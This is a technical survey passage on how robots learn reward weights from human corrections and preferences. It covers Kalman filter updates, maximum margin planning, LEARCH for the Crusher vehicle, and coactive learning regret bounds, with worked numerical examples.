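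An older criterion, maximum volume removal, rates these two questions equally because it depends only on how well the robot can predict the answer. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) used this criterion to generate several questions at once. Finding the best whole series of questions is computationally intractable in general, so in practice robots choose greedily, one question or batch at a time. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) points out that a robot asking one question at a time has to wait for each answer before it can prepare the next question.

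Questions also take up people's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from the value of each question, and the robot stops asking when no question's value exceeds its penalty. They also prove that a robot learns at least as much by collecting demonstrations before asking questions as by doing the reverse. The proof assumes that a demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it. Corrections don't meet this assumption because they depend on what the robot was doing at the time, so the proof doesn't show whether a robot should wait for corrections before asking questions.

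### A Kalman filter for the weights

To choose a good question, a robot needs to know which weights it is unsure of, and the feature-difference update keeps no record of this. Losey and O'Malley added one in 2018 with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights, which may drift slightly between corrections:

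θ^t = θ^{t−1} + m^t,

where m^t is Gaussian noise with covariance M. The measurement is the feature totals of the preferred trajectory:

Φ(ξ_h) = Φ(ξ*(θ)) + n,

where ξ*(θ) is the best trajectory under the weights θ, and n is Gaussian noise with covariance N.

The filter stores an estimate θ̂ and a covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal entries are the variances of the weights. It also needs the matrix J, which describes how the feature totals of the best trajectory change when the weights change slightly. Writing Σ⁻ for Σ + M, the uncertainty just before the correction, the update is

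K = Σ⁻Jᵀ(JΣ⁻Jᵀ + N)⁻¹

θ̂ ← θ̂ + KΔΦ

Σ ← (I − KJ)Σ⁻.

The feature difference appears because the filter compares the measured features with the predicted ones, which are those of the plan, the best trajectory under θ̂. The Kalman gain K replaces the step size α. Because K is a matrix, each weight can change at its own rate.

Suppose the laptop weight has variance 0.01, the table weight has variance 1, and the measurement noise has variance 0.5. Suppose also that each weight affects only its own feature, so J is the identity matrix. A push that changes both features by one unit then moves the laptop weight by 0.02 and the table weight by 0.67, whereas the feature-difference update would move both by α. If the laptop is too far away for its weight to affect the plan, the corresponding entries of J are zero, so the laptop weight does not change and the robot remains unsure of it.

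The drift term M keeps the gain from falling to zero, so the robot can keep adapting when a person changes their mind. In the scalar example, where J is 1, a filter with N = 0.5 and M = 0.05 settles at a gain of about 0.27.

The measurement equation assumes that people aim for the best trajectory and miss by a random amount, which is a stronger assumption than the feature-difference update needs, since the update requires only that people improve on the plan. In the scalar example, a filter without drift treats each halfway correction as a noisy measurement of the ideal. After 20 corrections, it reaches only 1.51, compared with 1.99 for the feature-difference update.

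The matrix J is also a problem when the planner chooses between separate routes. A slight change in the weights then usually leaves the plan unchanged, so J is zero and the push doesn't change the filter's estimate. For their simulations, Losey and O'Malley used an unscented Kalman filter, which tries several sets of weights spread around the estimate instead of relying on the slope at one point.

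### Two uses for the uncertainty

The new covariance depends on the scene and the plan but not on what the person does, so the robot can calculate it before anyone touches the arm. Losey and O'Malley use this to choose the scene in which the robot will ask for its next correction. The robot compares starting positions, or layouts in a simulator, and picks the one that will leave the least overall uncertainty. For example, it starts between a laptop and a table if it is equally unsure about both, but nearer the table if it is less sure about that. This gives a robot that learns from corrections some of the advantages of asking questions, provided that it can choose where to start or rearrange the scene, which it usually can't do while actually delivering coffee.

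The other use comes once people have stopped correcting the robot. The robot takes its estimate of the weights and adds sets of weights that lie one standard deviation away in each direction given by the covariance. It then looks for the trajectory with the best worst-case reward over all these sets. For example, suppose the weight on crossing the table has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and going round it lowers the reward by 0.5 because the path is longer. A robot that uses only its estimate crosses the table, but a cautious robot goes round because crossing lowers the reward by 1 in the worst case.

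Finding the trajectory with the best worst case is hard for an arm with many joints, so Losey and O'Malley reverse the order of the calculation. For each set of weights, the robot finds the highest reward it could get, then plans for the set where that reward is lowest. This gives the same answer in the table example, but the shortcut always yields a trajectory that is best for one set of weights, so it can miss a compromise that is second-best for all of them.

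In their learning simulations, a robot carried coffee in 48 scenes, and a simulated person wanted it to cross one region and avoid another. The person corrected the robot by moving only the waypoint furthest from its desired position towards that position. These corrections were biased, which violates the filter's assumption about noise. Even so, the filter had lower error in the weights and lower regret than the feature-difference update. Choosing scenes actively helped most when the robot already knew one weight well.

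Losey and O'Malley set the step size of the feature-difference update to the filter's average gain at each correction, so both rules slowed down together. The filter's advantage came from fitting the gain to each weight and scene. In the simulation where one weight was nearly correct from the start, the filter also began with a variance of 0.01 for that weight and 1 for the other, while the feature-difference update used a single step size for both. A separate step size for each weight could have used the same information, but the simulations did not test this. They also involved no human participants.

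### Several pushes with one aim

The Kalman filter still treats the errors in successive corrections as unrelated. Li and colleagues give a case where this fails. Two robot arms carry a bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table, and the person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from the wet area squeezes the bag, and then pushing the other arm in the same direction restores the bag's shape. A robot that considers only the first push learns that the person wants the bag squeezed.

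Their model scores the whole sequence of K pushes:

D = Σᵢ d^{K−i} θ · Φ(ξ_hⁱ) − λ Σᵢ ‖u_hⁱ‖².

Here ξ_hⁱ is the path after the i-th push. Each push deforms the path left by the previous one. When d is below 1, earlier paths get less weight, and the last term is the usual penalty for effort. Intermediate paths count because people are unlikely to crush the groceries on the way to a good final position. The probability of a sequence is roughly exp(D) divided by the value of exp(D) for the best K pushes under the same weights.

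This division keeps the robot from treating the distortion caused by the first push as evidence that the person wants it. In a simple example, each push moves one arm and gives one unit of progress towards the right place. The first push also adds one unit of distortion. The next push removes that unit if the person switches arms, or adds another if they push the same arm again. One candidate person has weights of (2, −1) on progress and distortion, and the other, who likes a squeezed bag, has (2, +1). In this example, d is 1 and every push takes the same effort.

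| Evidence so far | Feature-difference likelihood | Sequence model |
|---|---|---|
| First arm pushed | 7.4 to 1 for squeezing | Even |
| Both arms pushed | Even | 7.4 to 1 against squeezing |

In the sequence model, the first push gives no evidence about distortion, because every available push would have distorted the bag. The second push does, since someone who liked a squeezed bag would have pushed the same arm again. The feature differences for the two pushes add up to (2, 0), so under that likelihood the second push only cancels the robot's earlier mistake. Before the second push, a robot that learns online may already have replanned to squeeze the bag.

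Li and colleagues compared their model with one that treated pushes as independent and one that used only the final path. Fifteen people used arrow keys to correct simulated robots in a web browser. With a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence of pushes, because people could fix nearly everything. Accuracy from the final path dropped sharply with two robots.

Nine people then corrected two real Franka arms carrying a bag, five times each. The robot had to identify the person's reward from three candidates. The sequence model was right 82% of the time, the final-path model 53% and the independent model 31%. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time, so treating the pushes as independent was no better than guessing. The independent model sometimes gave the correct reward a high probability at first, then lowered it as more pushes arrived.

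The task suited the sequence model because the instructions prevented people from moving both arms at once, and no single push could move the bag without changing its shape. The robot searches for the best corrections in advance, so it has to repeat the search in every new scene before it can learn from anyone.

### Comparisons from before the correction

The motion leading up to a correction can also supply comparisons. Wang and Fitzgerald hypothesised that the robot's behaviour keeps losing value in the person's judgement until they step in. If so, each moment before the intervention is preferable to the next moment, and one correction yields dozens of pairs. In an alternative version, the value rises to a peak before it falls. Nobody can observe when the peak occurred, so the algorithm alternates between estimating its position and retraining the value function.

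For each pair, the probability that the person prefers a to b is

P(a preferred to b) = F((V(a) − V(b)) / s),

where V is the learned value, s is the assumed amount of noise and F is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve looks much like Bradley–Terry's, but it reacts differently to surprises. With a linear value and s = 1, the multipliers on ΔΦ in the gradient are as follows.

| θ · ΔΦ | Feature-difference | Bradley–Terry | Normal distribution |
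|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 2.37 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Under both probability models, a comparison that the current weights already explain barely changes them. When a comparison contradicts the current weights, the Bradley–Terry multiplier never exceeds 1, while the normal model's multiplier keeps growing with the size of the contradiction. An accidental push would therefore distort the weights more under the normal model.

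The extra pairs would add little to the feature-difference update, because summing the differences between neighbouring moments would cancel everything except the difference between the start of the motion and the moment of intervention. A model whose multiplier varies from pair to pair avoids this cancellation.

With neural-network value functions, the steadily decreasing version inferred the person's goal with an error of 0.16, compared with 0.24 for the version with a peak. Comparing the corrected and planned motions at matched points did better than both. The decreasing version was better than the matched-points version at predicting when the person would step in. In tuning runs with the broadest time weighting, it was off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 for the matched-points version. Comparing only neighbouring moments gave lower average errors than comparing all pairs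 of moments, which suggests that an intervention is more informative about recent changes than about the whole motion before it.

A model that combined one value function for the motion before the intervention with another for the correction did well on both tasks, but it was not significantly better than the best single model on either. It performed similarly for people whose corrections it had not seen in training. Shuffling the order of the learned values made timing predictions worse for five of the six models tested, so those predictions depended on how the values changed over time.

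The assumption of falling value only roughly explains why people intervene. Wang and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, people tended to step in sooner when the robot seemed more competent, which a decline in the robot's behaviour wouldn't explain. Wang and Fitzgerald also trained the value functions using the true goal of each trial, which a robot would not know during a task, and adjusted them until the preferences pointed to that goal. A robot could use these value functions with a new person, but it could not train them from that person's pushes alone.

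## Comparison with maximum margin planning

The updates so far all start from a model of how likely a person is to make a given correction. Maximum margin planning leads to nearly the same rule without using probabilities. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich developed it in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006) for robots that drive across open country. Such a robot uses its sensor readings to assign a cost to each patch of ground, then searches for the route with the lowest total cost. Engineers often set these costs by hand and adjusted them until the robot behaved sensibly. They usually knew which route they wanted, so Ratliff and colleagues had the robot learn the costs from example routes instead. A cost is a negative reward, and the formulas below still use rewards.

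### Beating every alternative by a margin

In this method, a complete demonstration takes the place of ξ_h. The loss L(ξ) measures how badly another trajectory ξ matches it. The simplest loss counts the states that ξ visits and the demonstration does not, so L(ξ_h) is zero. The method looks for weights that satisfy

θ · Φ(ξ_h) ≥ θ · Φ(ξ) + L(ξ)

for every possible ξ. A route that almost follows the demonstration may score almost as well, but a very different route has to score much lower.

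This constraint is too easy to meet on its own. If the demonstration leads every other route by any amount at all, multiplying the weights by a large enough number stretches the lead to any margin, and the planner still chooses the same routes. The method therefore prefers small weights. It also has to cope with demonstrations that no weights can fully explain, so it allows shortfalls but penalises them. With n demonstrations, it minimises

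C(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ [max_ξ (θ · Φᵢ(ξ) + Lᵢ(ξ)) − θ · Φᵢ(ξ_hⁱ)] + (ρ/2)‖θ‖².

The bracket is the shortfall for demonstration i, which is zero when the demonstration beats every other trajectory by the required margin. ρ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The original papers use λ for this, but here λ is the effort penalty. C is convex, so a descent method can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

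The maximum in the bracket covers every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the map. But only the route that comes closest to breaking the constraint, or breaks it by most, matters, and an ordinary planner can find it. The robot adds each state's loss to its reward and plans as usual:

ξ_aug = arg max [θ · Φ(ξ) + L(ξ)].

This is loss-augmented planning. The planner gets a bonus for straying from the demonstration, so the demonstration has to win with a handicap.

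C has a corner wherever the best augmented route changes, and no gradient exists there. The subgradient method replaces the gradient with the slope of any plane that touches the function at that point and never rises above it. For a single demonstration, one such slope is Φ(ξ_aug) − Φ(ξ_h) + ρθ. Stepping the other way gives

θ ← θ + α_t(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_aug)) − α_tρθ.

In the online version, the robot plans a route, sees the right one, updates its weights and moves on to the next problem. Ratliff and colleagues mention that the robot could instead see corrections to its suggested path, so they anticipated this way of learning from corrections.

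### Three routes

Suppose a robot can take three routes, with feature totals a = (1, 0), b = (0.8, 0.5) and c = (0, 1). Someone demonstrates b, and the current weights are (1, 0.5).

| Route | Score | Loss | Score plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| b (demonstrated) | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| c | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |

The robot already prefers b, so ΔΦ is zero and the feature-difference update leaves the weights unchanged. The augmented planner chooses c, because b's reward exceeds c's by only 0.55 and the loss requires a margin of 1. Without the ρ term, the weights change by α(b − c), or α(0.8, −0.5).

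That step also reduces b's lead over a, which was only 0.05. The next table shows the updates with α = 1 and ρ = 0, using the same demonstration each time.

| Update | Augmented planner chooses | New weights | Robot would now take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | (1.8, 0) | a |
| 2 | a | (1.6, 0.5) | a |
| 3 | a | (1.4, 1.0) | b |
| 4 | c | (2.2, 0.5) | a |
| 5 | a | (2.0, 1.0) | b |
| 6 | a | (1.8, 1.5) | b |
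| 7 | c | (2.6, 1.0) | a |
| 8 | a | (2.4, 1.5) | b |

After the eighth update, b leads a by 0.27 and c by 1.17. Both leads are large enough that the augmented planner chooses b, and the weights stop changing. But the robot started out taking the right route, and four of the first seven updates gave it weights that would make it take the wrong one. A smaller step size only delays the switch to a wrong route. With α = 0.1, the robot switches to route a after the second update.

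This matters only if the robot learns during a task, because it then acts on all the intermediate weights, not just the final ones.

The margin has a gentler effect when trajectories vary continuously and the loss is smooth. If the loss in the scalar example is a quarter of the squared distance from the corrected height, the augmented plan is twice as far from the correction as the ordinary plan. With ρ = 0, the margin then doubles the size of each update, which halves the largest stable α from 4 to 2. The update is zero once the plan matches the correction.

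### The two updates side by side

Bajcsy and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their rule reduces to online maximum margin planning if ξ_h counts as the demonstration. In the journal version, Losey and colleagues call the rule "analogous to online Maximum Margin Planning without the loss function" if the robot treats the correction as a new demonstration. The three-route example shows that the added condition, removing the loss function, is necessary because the two rules otherwise make different updates from the same demonstration.

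It isn't quite sufficient. Without the loss, ξ_aug is the ordinary plan ξ_r, and the maximum margin update becomes

θ ← (1 − α_tρ)θ + α_tΔΦ.

This matches the feature-difference update only if ρ is zero as well and the step size stays constant. The online algorithm that Ratliff and colleagues analyse has a positive ρ and a step size of 1/(ρt) at the t-th problem. Working through the updates with that step size gives

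θ = (1/ρ) × (average of the feature differences so far),

whereas the feature-difference update gives θ̂⁰ plus α times their sum. The first step of the online algorithm erases the starting weights completely, because 1 − α₁ρ is zero. Ratliff and colleagues suggest penalising distance from a prior belief about the weights instead of distance from zero, which would keep θ̂⁰, but the rule would still add an average where the other adds a sum.

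The difference is large in the scalar example. With ρ = 2, the first update is the same as for α = 0.5. With the loss removed, the estimates are 0.5, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.42, and they settle at 0.4, although the true weight is 2. Shrinking the weights does no harm when the robot learns all of them, because only their ratios affect the plan. But in this example the cost of reaching down has a fixed weight, as path length did in the 2017 user study, so a smaller estimate changes the plan.

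| | Feature-difference update | Online maximum margin planning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of ξ_h | Estimate based on a push | Complete demonstration |
| Timing | During the task, whenever someone pushes | After each task, to improve the next |
| ξ_h compared with | Current plan, ξ_r | Loss-augmented plan, ξ_aug |
| Planner calls per update | One, to act | Two, one to act and one to learn |
| Margin | None | Grows with the loss |
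| Regulariser or prior | Gaussian prior around θ̂⁰ | Penalty on the size of the weights |
| Step size | Constant α | 1/(ρt) |
| Guarantee | Weights get closer to θ* if ξ_h beats the plan and α is small enough | Average loss tends to zero if some weights meet every margin |

Replanning already limits how quickly a robot arm can respond to a push, and a second, similar planner call at every update would make each response take about twice as long. The loss also changes with every push, since it measures distance from the latest ξ_h.

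On a grid map, A* search finds the best augmented route exactly. A trajectory optimiser for an arm improves one path at a time and could easily miss a distant route like c. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell acknowledge that planners become approximate, and often random, as the number of dimensions grows.

The guarantee for the online version limits the total loss of the routes that the robot plans over n problems. If some weights θ_m would have met every margin, and the features in each state have a length of at most 1, the total is no greater than

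(1 + ln n)/ρ + nρ‖θ_m‖².

With the best choice of ρ, this bound grows in proportion to ‖θ_m‖√(n(1 + ln n)). The paper's simplified bound is half what this substitution gives, but it grows at the same rate. The bound on the average loss per problem therefore falls slowly as n grows, by a factor of about seven between 100 problems and 10,000. It gives little assurance when a person pushes a robot arm only four times during one task.

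The two guarantees also concern different things. The loss in maximum margin planning measures how far the robot's route is from the demonstrated one. Ratliff and colleagues want the robot to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour, and they do not assume that the demonstrator has a true reward function. The Bayesian derivation instead treats a correction as evidence about θ*, which the robot can use to find a better path than any the person has shown it.

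### What the margin buys

If all the weights are zero, every trajectory has the same score and so every trajectory is optimal, including the demonstration. A method that asks only for the demonstration to be optimal can return these useless weights. Removing the loss from C, and setting ρ to zero, leaves

max_ξ θ · Φ(ξ) − θ · Φ(ξ_h),

which is never negative and is zero when θ is zero. The feature-difference update is a downhill step on this function too.

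Once the loss is included, zero weights leave a shortfall of 1 in the three-route example, because c scores as well as b when it should score 1 less. The slope of C at zero is (−0.8, 0.5) for any ρ, so zero weights never minimize C.

A robot that learns online needs this protection less, because it starts with weights that already produce a plan and changes them only when someone pushes it. The danger is greater if the robot stores the corrections and later searches for the weights that fit them best.

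The other benefit is tolerance of small measurement errors. With the weights (1, 0.5), route b beats a by 0.05. If the robot measures b's first feature as 0.74 instead of 0.8, b scores 0.99 and loses to a. The smallest weights that meet both margins are (2, 1.2), which put b ahead of a by 0.2 and ahead of c by 1. With the same measurement error, b still beats a, by 2.08 to 2. The robot can now underestimate that feature by up to 0.1 before b loses its lead, compared with 0.05 before. Multiplying the original weights by four would also meet both margins, but the tolerance would stay at 0.05, which is why the method looks for small weights.

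A simpler version of the method uses the same margin for every alternative. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which infers reward functions from the behaviour of language models, describes this version in its background material. It notes that the size of a constant margin is arbitrary, because rescaling the weights rescales the margin.

The relative sizes of the margins do matter. With a margin of 1 for both a and c, the smallest weights in the example are (3.33, 3.33), so the two features count equally. With margins of 0.2 for a and 1 for c, the second feature counts 0.6 times as much as the first. Under this loss, mistaking a for b is a minor error, so the method keeps a greater distance from c.

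The best evidence for scaling the margin comes from character recognition. In *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich compared three methods that recognise the letters in a word together. One scaled the margin with the loss, one had a constant margin, and one had no margin. Each of ten rounds used 600 training examples and 5,500 test examples. The method with the scaled margin made noticeably fewer errors on new words than the other two. The one with a constant margin came second, and the one with no margin quickly overfitted.

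The three methods used the same step sizes and the same penalty on large weights, so the margin probably explains the difference. However, all three had the correct answer for every training example and could go through the examples many times. A robot learning during a task has only a rough estimate of the correct answer and usually receives each correction once.

### From satellite images to LEARCH

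The original route-planning experiments mostly demonstrated what the method could do. Ratliff and colleagues gave the robot a single example path on a satellite image, using features based on five classes of colour. In a separate part of the map, it then planned routes along roads if the example had followed a road, and routes that stayed hidden if the example had kept to the trees. In a second experiment, it used laser readings from a helicopter and learned to avoid buildings and grass in favour of roads.

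Two alternatives did worse than maximum margin planning on the laser data. The first, a classifier that predicted the next move, was right about 70% to 85% of the time, but its errors added up to poor routes. For the second, a trainer labelled regions as low, medium or high cost. The resulting map looked right, but the planner's routes were significantly worse, even though the trainer had already seen the maps that maximum margin planning produced. People may find it easier to judge a route than to assign costs to terrain, which is also part of the argument for learning from corrections.

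With a linear cost function and only blurred versions of a greyscale image as features, the learned costs varied so little that the robot took the shortest route. *Learning to Search* addresses this limitation with a family of methods called LEARCH, which replace the linear function. At each round, the robot marks the points along the augmented plan for a higher cost and those along the example for a lower cost. A standard regression method, such as a neural network or a decision tree, fits a function to these marks, and the robot adds a multiple of it to the logarithm of the cost. Using the logarithm keeps every cost positive, as A* requires, and lets costs vary over a much wider range. On the greyscale image, a version with linear regression learned the right behaviour in six rounds.

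Ratliff and colleagues used LEARCH to make maps for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle. On test paths from a team member who had not worked on the maps, LEARCH had an average loss of 0.551, compared with 0.675 for a map that an engineer had tuned by hand. In two field comparisons, Crusher drove slightly further with the learned map but incurred 23% and 15% less cost, according to its onboard sensors. Crusher used LEARCH maps for more than 600 kilometres of monitored driving. These results show that a robot can learn a useful cost function on a large scale from comparisons between planned and preferred paths, although Crusher's maps were learned before it set off.

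### When the preferred trajectory is only an improvement

Maximum margin planning treats the human's trajectory as a demonstration of the best route. It can therefore learn the wrong reward weights from corrections, because a correction is only meant to improve on the planned trajectory, and people often stop correcting before they reach their ideal.

Suppose the person's true weights in the three-route example are instead (0.5, 1). Routes a, b and c are then worth 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 to them, so they like c best. The robot starts with weights of (1, 0) and plans a, and the person pushes it as far as b. With α = 1 and ρ = 0, both rules move the weights to (0.8, 0.5), and the robot switches to b.

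The person now leaves the robot alone, because the gain from b to c isn't worth another push, so the feature-difference update doesn't change the weights. If maximum margin planning treats b as a demonstration again, the augmented planner picks c, and the update shifts the weights away from c, to (1.6, 0). The robot then goes back to a, the route the person has just corrected, and the distance from the true weights rises from 0.58 to 1.49. A smaller step would also have been in the wrong direction, because the update is meant to make b beat c by 1, although the person prefers c.

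The allowance for shortfalls helps somewhat. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, counts it as an advantage over apprenticeship learning, an older method that matches the expert's feature totals. When the expert is imperfect, the older method may return zero weights, while maximum margin planning can still find informative ones. That comparison covers flawed demonstrations in general, but the kind of flaw matters. Random errors tend to cancel out, but someone who always stops short makes the same error every time, and allowing for the shortfall doesn't correct it. The online guarantee is also weaker in this case. For imperfect data, Ratliff and colleagues add the total shortfall of the best weights to the bound, so a steady shortfall on every problem keeps the average loss from falling to zero.

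The Crusher team met a similar problem with human examples, which were often a few per cent longer than necessary. If all the ground looks the same to the robot and the example takes a wide detour, no positive cost can make the detour the lowest-cost route. Every update therefore lowers the cost of that kind of ground, and the robot then underestimates that cost elsewhere. Scaling the visit counts of the example and the planned route to the same overall size before comparing them removes this effect, and it lowered the loss on the test paths.

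*Learning to Search* also describes a way to treat each example as approximate. The robot draws a corridor around the demonstrated path, finds the best path inside it under the current costs, and uses that path in place of the example. This improved the results as long as the corridor wasn't too wide. It also makes the objective non-convex, so training could in principle settle on poor costs, but the team found the results satisfactory when they had more than a few examples. A robot arm could likewise treat a push as a rough indication of where the path should go.

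Using a corridor still assumes that the best path is near ξ_h, whereas coactive learning assumes only that ξ_h tends to be better than the plan. Jain and colleagues report that coactive learning's regret bounds nevertheless shrink at the same rate as those for algorithms that learn from optimal demonstrations.

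## Coactive learning and regret guarantees

In coactive learning, a system proposes an output, a person returns a somewhat better one, and the system learns from the difference. Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced the model in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), with search engines in mind. Someone who sees pages A, B, C and D and clicks on B and D would probably have preferred the order B, D, A, C, although that is unlikely to be the best possible order. Similarly, people who correct a few words of a machine translation improve it without making it perfect. Shivaswamy and Joachims conjectured that the model would also suit personal robots.

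For a robot, each round starts with a scene and a task. The robot proposes its planned trajectory ξ_r and the person returns ξ_h. The regret in that round is the reward the robot loses by proposing ξ_r instead of ξ*, the best trajectory under the person's true weights:

θ* · Φ(ξ*) − θ* · Φ(ξ_r).

The robot never observes this number. It learns only which of two paths the person prefers, but its average regret over T rounds still has a provable limit.

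### How much better a correction has to be

The limit depends on how much of the possible improvement each correction supplies. Feedback has informativeness κ, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, if every correction satisfies

θ* · ΔΦ ≥ κ [θ* · Φ(ξ*) − θ* · Φ(ξ_r)].

A person with κ = 1 always returns a best trajectory, while one with κ = 0.1 supplies at least a tenth of the available gain. In the scalar example, the ideal person lowers the path halfway to where they want it. The lost reward is proportional to the square of the remaining distance, so halving the distance recovers three-quarters of that loss, and κ is 0.75. Informativeness κ falls as the effort penalty λ rises. The person who finds pushing harder, with λ = 2, closes only a fifth of the distance, and κ drops to 0.36.

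Some corrections fall short of any fixed κ, so Shivaswamy and Joachims add a slack term ζ, which is zero or positive:

θ* · ΔΦ ≥ κ [θ* · Φ(ξ*) − θ* · Φ(ξ_r)] − ζ.

When the person pushed the arm away from the box, the deformed path became longer, still touched the box and lost 0.5 units of reward. If the best available path clears the box and is worth 2 units more than the plan, then with κ = 0.5 the correction should have gained 1 unit. It lost 0.5 instead, so its slack is 1.5. Any correction fits the definition if the slack is large enough, but the guarantee gets weaker as the slack adds up. The robot can learn without knowing κ or ζ. Another version of the definition requires improvement only on average over the person's possible responses, which covers pushes that sometimes go wrong at random.

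To check that ordinary behaviour can supply improvements, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 undergraduates who had each answered ten questions with Google. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the original list, then scored both lists against relevance judgements from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing, so the two lists were identical. The clicks remained accurate for students who had unknowingly received a reversed list or one with the top two results swapped. This is good evidence about clicks, but a click identifies a whole page the student chose, whereas a robot has to construct most of ξ_h from a push.

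### The preference perceptron

The basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero and adds the feature difference after each round:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + ΔΦ.

This is the feature-difference update with α = 1. Any other positive step size would produce the same plans because it would multiply every weight by the same number. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the rule as a gradient step on the loss 1 − θ · ΔΦ. Apart from the constant and the effort penalty, this loss is the negative log-probability from the Bayesian derivation.

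The proof of the regret bound compares two measures of the learned weights. Let R be the greatest length that a vector of feature totals can have. The first part shows that the weights grow slowly. After one update, their squared length is

‖θ̂ + ΔΦ‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + 2θ̂ · ΔΦ + ‖ΔΦ‖².

The middle term is zero or negative because the plan has the highest reward under θ̂, and the last term is at most 4R². The squared length of the weight vector therefore rises by at most 4R² per round, so its length after T rounds is at most 2R√T.

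This step can fail with a poor planner. If the planner misses a path that its own weights would favour, and the person points to that path, the middle term is positive. An error of at most ε under the current weights does little harm, because it only replaces 4R² with 4R² + 2ε. However, the weights grow as the robot learns, so if the planner keeps missing the same detour, its error under those weights grows too. The length of the weight vector can then grow in proportion to T, and the final bound no longer falls to zero.

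The second part adds up the improvements. Since the weights are the sum of all the feature differences,

θ* · θ̂ = Σ θ* · ΔΦ.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the inner product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so the total improvement from all T corrections is at most 2R‖θ*‖√T. This bound still holds when some corrections are harmful, but those contribute negative terms, so the total can be small even when there are large regrets, because large losses cancel them out.

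The definition of informativeness handles that problem in the last step. It says that the total improvement is at least κ times the total regret, minus the total slack. Dividing by κT gives

average regret ≤ 2R‖θ*‖ / (κ√T) + (1/κT) Σ ζ.

The harmful push near the box adds 1.5/0.5 = 3 to the bound on total regret. One such push in 100 rounds raises the bound on average regret by 0.03. If one round in ten has such a push, the bound on average regret stays above 0.3 however long the robot learns.

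Without slack, and with R = ‖θ*‖ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the bound is 0.4 after 100 corrections and 0.1 after 1,600. At T = 4 the bound is 2, which is the greatest regret possible in one round, so it gives no information about a robot that receives four pushes while carrying a mug.

The theorem also requires the robot to learn every weight. In the scalar example, the cost of reaching down has a fixed weight, and the regret depends on the step size. With α = 4, the estimate alternates between 4 and 0 forever, and the regret is 2 in every round. The robot in the 2017 user study had a fixed weight on path length, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

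No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with an example in which each of T rounds involves a new feature. The robot chooses between +1 and −1 of the feature, and the person always prefers the other one. Each weight has size 1/√T, so θ* has length 1 and each mistake adds 2/√T to the total regret. The average regret is therefore 2/√T, which equals the perceptron's upper bound, even though the corrections are perfect. But the example needs as many weights as rounds. A robot with ten weights would run out of new features after ten rounds, so better guarantees are possible when the number of weights is fixed.

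If the robot changes its weights only once every k rounds, the first term of the regret bound grows by a factor of √k. For a robot that counts a half-second push as 50 corrections and replans only at the end, the factor is about 7.

### Groceries and household chores

*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) adapted the perceptron to robot arms. The system described objects by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic, and learned separate weights for each pairing of a property of the carried object with a property of a nearby one. Each pairing had four features: the distance to a collision along three axes, and whether the nearby object was directly below. Those six properties give 36 pairings and 144 weights, far more than in the two-feature examples. Another 75 features described the arm's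 posture, the movement of the carried object and its distance from its surroundings. Because the weights belong to properties, correcting how the robot carries a glass of water above a laptop also changes how it carries other liquids over other electronic devices.

The planner ranked only a random sample of trajectories, which affects the first part of the proof. When a user picks a better path from the ranked list, θ̂ · ΔΦ cannot be positive, because the plan was at the top of that list. The guarantee then holds, but only relative to the best path in the sample. When a user moves a waypoint by hand, the new path may fall outside the sample and score higher than the plan under the robot's own weights, in which case the proof no longer applies.

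The 2013 experiments used 16 grocery-checkout tasks on the Baxter robot, and Jain and colleagues later added 35 household tasks for the PR2. They ran both batch experiments and sessions in which people corrected the robots, and compared the perceptron with a method that learns from noisy demonstrations. They report that the robots quickly learned good trajectories for individual tasks and did well on new tasks.

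In the user study described earlier, Baxter's users were satisfied after about five corrections per task. With κ = 0.5, the theoretical bound after five corrections is still 1.79 out of a possible 2. The theorem holds even if an opponent picks the worst possible scene every time, whereas the checkout tasks were related and the features suited them. The evidence that a few corrections are enough therefore comes from the experiments, and it depends partly on the users' judgement of when to stop.

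### When the person returns the best trajectory

Online inverse linear optimization, where the person always chooses the best option under their true weights, has stronger guarantees. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, give the example of a medical resident who suggests a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the senior doctor chose. Work in this setting bounds the total regret over all rounds instead of the average. The number of weights is d, although some papers call it n.

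Bärmann and colleagues began this line of work with online gradient descent. As Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) explain in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, their idea was to treat −θ · ΔΦ as a cost. A gradient step on that cost is the feature-difference update again, so the squared length of the error e = θ* − θ̂ changes by α²‖ΔΦ‖² − 2α(e · ΔΦ), as in the step-size limit for several weights. Since the squared error cannot fall below zero,

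Σ e · ΔΦ ≤ ‖e⁰‖² / 2α + (α/2) Σ ‖ΔΦ‖²,

where e⁰ is the initial error. The total regret is no larger than the left-hand side, because θ̂ · ΔΦ is never positive. With α = ‖e⁰‖ / (2R√T), the right-hand side is at most 2R‖e⁰‖√T. This matches the perceptron's rate, but it also covers a robot that starts with non-zero weights or keeps some of them fixed at their true values, and it rewards a good initial estimate. With a constant α, the bound on average regret levels off at 2αR² instead of falling to zero.

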